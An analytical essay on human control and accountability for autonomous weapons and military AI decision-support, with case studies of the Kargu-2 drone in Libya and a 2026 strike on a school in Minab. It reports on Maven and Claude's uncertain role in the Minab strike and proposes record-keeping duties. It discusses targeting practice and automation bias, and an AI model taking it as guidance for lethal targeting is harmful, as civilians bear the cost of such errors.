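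An operator may also behave differently in combat than in an exercise. Operators will probably read more closely when they know an assessor is watching, and an exercise can't reproduce three nights without sleep or the fear that a missed target will kill friends. But people may also be more careful when real lives are at stake than when they are being scored. Even in a simulation, Holbrook and colleagues' participants were less willing to reclassify a civilian as an enemy than an enemy as a civilian.

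Airports reduce this problem by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, so that screeners never know when they are being tested. An army could do the same with targets, but it would have to keep every fake target that an operator approved from reaching a weapon. One failure could kill people, and few commanders would take that risk.

A safer method is to draw a random sample of a unit's past decisions, including rejections, and give a second team the information each officer had, but not the officer's decision. If the second team rejects 15 of 100 targets that the unit approved, the assessor has 15 decisions to ask about. These disagreements don't prove that the unit was wrong, because the second team may also be wrong and has the advantage of working in a quiet room.

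### Whether control can come before the attack

All these methods assume that somebody approves each target, but governments disagree about whether that is necessary. The GGE's chair put the question to them in an online consultation on 28 May 2025, which Varella (2025) describes in detail in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*.

Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that IHL does not always require direct control. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages a target. France expected people to exercise it by programming the weapon and limiting the mission, but also wanted the operator to be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during use and, in some situations, deactivate it. The ICRC didn't ask for direct physical control at all times either, as long as people kept control over the weapon's effects. Austria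 replied that people need control in both the development and the engagement phases, and that indirect control differs from direct control in quality and need not come earlier.

Human Rights Watch took the strictest position, that people should exercise control at the time of the attack and "not long before". It reasoned that the proportionality judgement has to reflect conditions at that moment, which can change quickly. It added that how meaningful a switch for stopping the weapon is depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

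The United States objected to any general standard of human judgement and control. It argued that international humanitarian law contains no such requirement, and that control over a weapon is one of several ways to comply with the law. Britain agreed that control isn't a separate legal requirement but called it essential for compliance.

The disagreement arises partly because governments have different cases in mind. Ireland suggested that a weapon on the open sea, with few civilians nearby, might need less direct control than one in a city. Similarly, in the invented example of the 40-minute search, control in advance may be enough in an empty place but not beside a town. Human Rights Watch warned that a weapon built for empty places is likely to spread or be misused elsewhere, which no rule about timing can prevent.

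Having a person approve each engagement does not guarantee judgement. If the account of 20-second approvals is true, those officers exercised less judgement over each target than a planner who spends two hours deciding where a munition may search. It is more useful for an assessor to ask how old the decision-maker's information was when the weapon struck, and how much could have changed in that time.

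South Africa distinguished control, which it tied to operating the weapon and engaging a target, from judgement, which includes the decision to use the weapon at all. It wanted an instrument to state both responsibilities explicitly. An assessor would then examine both the commander's decision and the operator's performance, even if one of them was sound.

If a person exercises control when planning the mission, testers could give a planner ten invented missions and plant a problem in three of them, such as an evacuation route that crosses the search area after dark. The planner passes by moving the area, shortening the search or refusing the mission. Each plan could take hours, however, so the assessor would have even fewer errors to count than in the test of approvals. The assessor would have to rely more on the planner's written reasons and on whether the planner had asked for newer information.

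### Software that only recommends targets

Lavender would probably fall outside an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, even if every claim about it were true. The draft that delegates discussed in September 2025 covered weapons that select and engage targets "without intervention by a human user" (quoted in Varella 2025, *Make It or Break It*). The Lieber Institute describes Lavender as a decision-support system. An officer approved the target and a pilot attacked it, so humans intervened, even if the officer gave the approval little thought. The September 2026 text keeps the condition that no human intervenes, although its looser wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers software connected directly to a weapon.

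Oddly, the instrument would cover a munition that searches an empty sea for warships within limits that a crew carefully considered, but not a system that sends a tired officer hundreds of names a day to approve, even though the officer might have less influence over who dies than the crew does. An earlier draft, from May 2025, asked states to detect and reduce automation bias as far as possible. That measure would help most where a person approves a machine's recommendations, which is how the systems outside the instrument work.

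These systems are also spreading faster than the rules for them. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each of the 20 now handles work that once took 100 people, workload is one of the first things to check.

International humanitarian law still applies to an attack that software recommended. By October 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that covers decision support. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to resist automation bias, but it is voluntary and gives outsiders no right to check whether states provide this training.

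Negotiators could close the gap by applying the same duties to anyone who approves a target, whether a munition or a program in a headquarters proposed it. The army would have to record what information each approver was shown, how long they took and what they decided, and test its officers with planted errors. The main objection is that "decision support" could cover almost any military software, even a digital map. Limiting the duties to software that names or ranks specific targets would meet most of that objection. The duties would still cover systems that armies use every day, so governments that resist checks on a few autonomous munitions would have more to lose by agreeing.

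## Investigating a suspected breach after an attack

Most suspicions about autonomous weapons will begin with a video, a crater or a survivor's account, because outsiders seldom see the attacker's logs. Several international bodies can investigate an attack, but none of them was created to find out whether a person controlled the weapon.

### Six steps and who can take them

Suppose a drone destroys a lorry, and the government of that country alleges that no person ordered the attack. A full inquiry would have six steps:

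1. Somebody receives the allegation. Under the UN Charter, the government can take it to the Security Council or the General Assembly.
2. Police, soldiers or deminers secure the wreckage and any data, on the authority of whoever controls the ground. UN investigators normally need that authority's permission to visit.
3. Weapons specialists establish which weapon hit the lorry and in what mode it was operating. A Security Council panel or a Human Rights Council commission can attempt this under the resolution that created it.
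4. Investigators obtain the operator's records. A panel can request them on the Security Council's authority, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) can request them from its member states, which have a treaty duty to cooperate. Only the attacker's own government can order the unit to hand them over.
5. The accused state replies. UN panels and commissions usually allow this under their own procedures. The ICC tries individuals, who have a right to defend themselves under its statute.
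6. The investigators make a finding and say how certain they are. A panel reports to a sanctions committee and a commission to the Human Rights Council, while ICC judges can convict.

UN investigators often use the standard "reasonable grounds to believe", which is much lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" required for a criminal conviction. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) uses both phrases in a single paragraph on how the panel establishes violations of international humanitarian law. An accused state could exploit that confusion. Investigators would do better to choose one standard and apply it separately to each question, because they may be certain which drone hit a lorry but have almost no evidence of whether it was in autonomous mode.

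### What the existing investigators can do

The Security Council creates panels of experts to monitor sanctions. The panels can travel, question governments and name violators, but they can't search a barracks or seize a computer. They exist only for countries under sanctions, and a permanent member of the Council can end one by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did with the panel on North Korea in March 2024.

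UN expert panels can be very good at tracing weapons. In January 2020 the cargo ship *Bana* left Turkey with Tunisia as its declared destination, then switched off its tracking signal for two and a half days. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found a receipt for fuel delivered to the ship in Tripoli during the gap. It also had three crew members' written testimony to Italian authorities and the crew's photographs of howitzers and anti-aircraft guns on board. Each piece of evidence supported the others, and most of it came from people outside the control of the governments involved.

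The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, can set up a commission of inquiry by majority vote, and no state has a veto. In June 2020 it created a fact-finding mission on Libya that covered events since 2016. Such commissions interview victims and analyse videos and satellite images, but they can't force a government to let them in or hand over records. Syria kept the Council's commission out for most of its civil war.

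The Secretary-General also has a mechanism for investigating the alleged use of chemical, biological and toxin weapons. The General Assembly requested it in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. Any UN member can report an alleged attack, and the Secretary-General can send specialists from a list of government nominees. In 2013 it took about five months to agree the terms of a team's visit to Syria. The team happened to be in Damascus when the Ghouta attack took place, and confirmed the use of sarin, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible.

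This mechanism does not cover drones, but the Assembly could request a similar one for autonomous weapons without waiting for consensus in the CCW. The investigators would still need permission to enter. They would also need a rule to apply, which investigators under the existing mechanism already had in the 1925 treaty banning the use of poison gas.

The ICC has stronger legal powers but a narrower role. It can try people for war crimes committed on the territory of its member states or by their nationals, and the Security Council can refer other situations to it. Even a member state can resist handing over evidence on national security grounds. The Court must also leave a case to national authorities if they are genuinely investigating it. Prosecutors have to prove a crime, and a commander who let a weapon search for too long has not necessarily committed one.

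### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from two sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. In spring 2020, forces of the UN-recognized government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back troops loyal to commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and other munitions of that kind. It added that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator, and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

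The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives into its target. Its maker, STM, is a Turkish company that Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) describes as state-owned.

The panel's wording is much less definite than many later accounts. Its use of "or" leaves unclear whether a Kargu-2 hit anything or ordinary armed drones made all the attacks. An operator may also use a data link with a weapon that doesn't require one. The panel gave no date or place for a Kargu-2 attack. Al-Monitor put the drone's use in March 2020, but the offensive began late that month, and the panel's table of weapons transfers lists 27 May as the date the panel identified the drone.

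The panel also did not establish that anyone died. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", but these appear to be Pantsir air-defence systems. The Verge, in an article reprinted in the ICRC's online casebook, took them to be Haftar's forces, but still noted that the panel had not said outright that people were killed. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) makes the same point.

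The evidence is also thin compared with the *Bana* case. A single footnote covers the whole account of how the war changed, citing confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The passage also refers to an annex on the Kargu-2, and the table names Turkey as responsible for supplying it. The footnote mentions no flight log or radio recording. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that it is hard to see how anyone could say the drones flew fully autonomously without equipment to intercept their radio signals. The confidential sources may have known more, but readers can't judge whether they did.

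The panel received little help from Turkey. It sent the government 19 letters over about 16 months and had received seven replies by the time it reported. It also wrote twice to Turkey's defence procurement agency and got no answer. Its list of correspondence with companies includes no letter to STM, although the panel may have raised the drone with the Turkish government.

STM later denied that its Kargu drone could attack autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet the company had marketed the Kargu as an autonomous attack drone, and KPBS (2021) reported that it could operate both autonomously and manually. These descriptions could all be true if STM meant that the drone flies and tracks objects by itself but needs a person to order the attack. Inspectors could test the denial by cutting the operator's link in a trial, provided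 the trial drone had the same software as the ones in Libya.

There is therefore good public evidence that Kargu-2 drones reached Libya, but the evidence that one chose and attacked a target there by itself is poor. Even proof of an autonomous attack wouldn't have proved a breach, because retreating soldiers who haven't surrendered are generally lawful targets and no treaty in 2020 required a person to order each attack.

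### Why wreckage seldom shows the mode

Investigators can often identify a weapon from fragments. After missiles hit the southern suburbs of Tripoli in April 2019, UN experts examined photographs of the debris. According to The New Arab's *Libya missile strikes point to possible UAE role*, they identified a Blue Arrow missile, which narrowed the likely source to China, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, the only countries that had it in service.

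The same method can show some of what a drone could do. A camera and a capable processor suggest that it could recognize objects, and a radio receiver suggests that it could take orders. But the software and its settings determine whether these parts need an operator's order to work, and the explosion usually destroys the memory that stored both.

Even if specialists can read the memory of a drone that crashed without exploding, they still have to show that nobody has altered the data since the crash. Haftar's forces, for example, had an obvious interest in how the world saw any Turkish drone they captured.

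Radio recordings can help show whether a person ordered the attack, but they may also be inconclusive. A command that arrives two seconds before the drone dives is good evidence that somebody did, if specialists can decode it. Silence is weaker evidence that nobody did, because the operator may have chosen the target before losing the link, or the drone may have been flying to fixed coordinates. Steady radio traffic doesn't prove that somebody ordered the attack, because a drone can send video to an operator who is only watching.

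### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that more than 170 people died, mostly pupils, while other reports estimate that about 120 children died. The navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards used buildings next to the school, and Just Security considers those buildings a lawful target.

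On 11 March the New York Times reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that the United States was responsible. According to Futurism's summary of the report, officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Two people confirmed to the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that early findings pointed to the US military. The Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that targeting systems did not exchange data.

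AI's role, if any, is much less clear. American forces used Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to choose priority targets during the campaign, and Maven drew on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered system.

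Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). In June, The Next Web's "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." reported that Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude". If Amodei didn't know how the military had used Claude, that remark is better evidence of the military's usual procedure than of what happened that day.

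Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the strike to people working from old information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but a reviewer who didn't compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the target. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that the software contributed. No published evidence shows that Maven ranked the site from the same outdated record, but if it did, it could have presented the mistaken target to an officer sooner and made the identification look more reliable.

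On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. The Pentagon opened its investigation that month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were demanding the results. In September, according to Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), officials involved in the inquiry described a "cascade of preventable failures" and said the United States had known within hours that it was responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an interest in the story. The Pentagon had still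 not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI".

Other investigators have few ways to speed this up. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the Court's jurisdiction over its territory. The Security Council could also refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent, and an honest mistake about the building would normally be a defence. The Asser Institute argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that those responsible could hardly deny that they at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians. ICC judges have generally required more than accepting a risk, so this argument might fail in court even if it is morally convincing.

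An instrument on lethal autonomous weapons would probably not apply to Minab either, because people reportedly approved the target before the missile flew to it. The case is still relevant to human control, since an officer can approve every strike without knowing that one of the buildings is a school.

### The records that would settle both cases

| Attack | Record | What it would settle | Who holds it, or may hold it |
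|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Software version and modes of the delivered drones | Whether they could attack without an operator | STM, Turkish government |
| Libya | Settings loaded before each launch | Whether the crew chose an autonomous mode, and with what limits | Launching unit, Libyan or Turkish |
| Libya | Video, link data and commands at the control station | Whether an operator chose the target and ordered the attack | Launching unit |
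| Libya | Memory of a drone that did not explode | Which mode was active | Haftar's forces, or whoever recovered it |
| Minab | Target file, with every change and its author | Who listed the building, when, and from what data | Central Command, Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Minab | The analyst's note and a list of who opened it | Where the warning stopped | US intelligence agencies |
| Minab | Maven's logs, with any requests to Claude and its answers | Whether software proposed, ranked or described the target | Pentagon, possibly Palantir |
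| Minab | Approval record, with times, legal advice and images viewed | Whether the person who approved the strike could judge it properly | Central Command |

Without help from a government or company, an outsider could realistically find only one of these, the memory of a failed drone. The Libyan records may no longer exist, because nobody is known to have had a duty to keep them. Most of the Minab records probably exist, and the Pentagon's investigators could already have used them to answer Congress's question about AI.

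### What states learn by investigating themselves

The Geneva talks have left investigations to the state concerned, and the December draft from the GGE on LAWS required only that the state's internal mechanisms be "effective". Self-investigation has a great advantage because a military investigator can order officers to answer questions and open secret files. A UN commission could not have found the analyst's note about Minab by studying the crater.

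The main weakness is that the state also decides what to look for and what to publish. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted its mistake only after the New York Times published an investigation using security-camera footage and interviews. An Air Force general then found no violation of law. The public first saw the military's video in January 2022, after the newspaper sued for it.

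Legislators can put some pressure on a military to release its findings. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Minab investigation is released. Iran has no comparable way to press the Pentagon, and many countries have no legislature willing to press their own military. Neither Turkey nor Libya is known to have published an inquiry into how the Kargu-2 operated in 2020.

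Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE in March that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. Accountability also depends on evidence, and if a unit deletes its logs after a month, an investigator may be unable to tell which officer, if any, was in control.

Negotiators could make the word "effective" more useful by defining it to require investigators from outside the unit's chain of command, a deadline for a first report, and a published finding on who or what selected the target. A government could meet all three requirements without revealing its intelligence sources. It could still publish a dishonest finding, but other governments would have a specific statement to compare with later evidence.

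### A duty to keep records and hand them over

An instrument could require each party to keep engagement records for two years. If another party questioned an attack, the attacking state would have 24 hours to protect the relevant records from deletion and 60 days to give them to a confidential technical body. Parties to the CCW's landmine protocol must already record where they lay mines and share those records after the fighting.

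In Libya, the technical body could have asked for the settings and control-station data of each Kargu-2 launch. These might have shown an operator choosing a truck, or a drone searching a permitted area by itself. If there were no records, the body couldn't have concluded that the drone had acted alone, but it could have found that the state had broken its duty to keep them. That finding wouldn't have required proof of what happened inside a destroyed drone.

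The duty would also help a state that is falsely accused. If STM was right about the Kargu-2, a few logs showing an operator's orders would have been far more persuasive than a press statement, and even more so if an outside body had stored the logs' hashes soon after the attacks.

Armies will object that such records reveal how they find targets. The technical body could start with the mode, the times and the operator's commands, and ask for images only if those left doubts. These records contain no source code or training data, which Turkey does not accept a duty to share. In a case like Minab, the target file would be more sensitive, and states would have to provide it only if negotiators extended the duty to cover decision-support software.

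Governments could still refuse to produce records. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found that Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had repeatedly failed to comply with a Security Council resolution by not answering the Panel's questions properly, and none suffered any obvious penalty. A duty to produce records would make refusal easier to prove, but other states would have to penalize it, for example by suspending sales of the weapon or its parts.

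The duty should cover suppliers as well as users. In Libya the launching unit would have known which setting it chose, but perhaps not what the software did in that setting. An exporting state could require the manufacturer to keep a copy of the software, and a list of the software's operating modes, for every batch it delivers. Investigators could then ask for a test of the version the drone carried on the day of the attack, even if the manufacturer had since replaced it.
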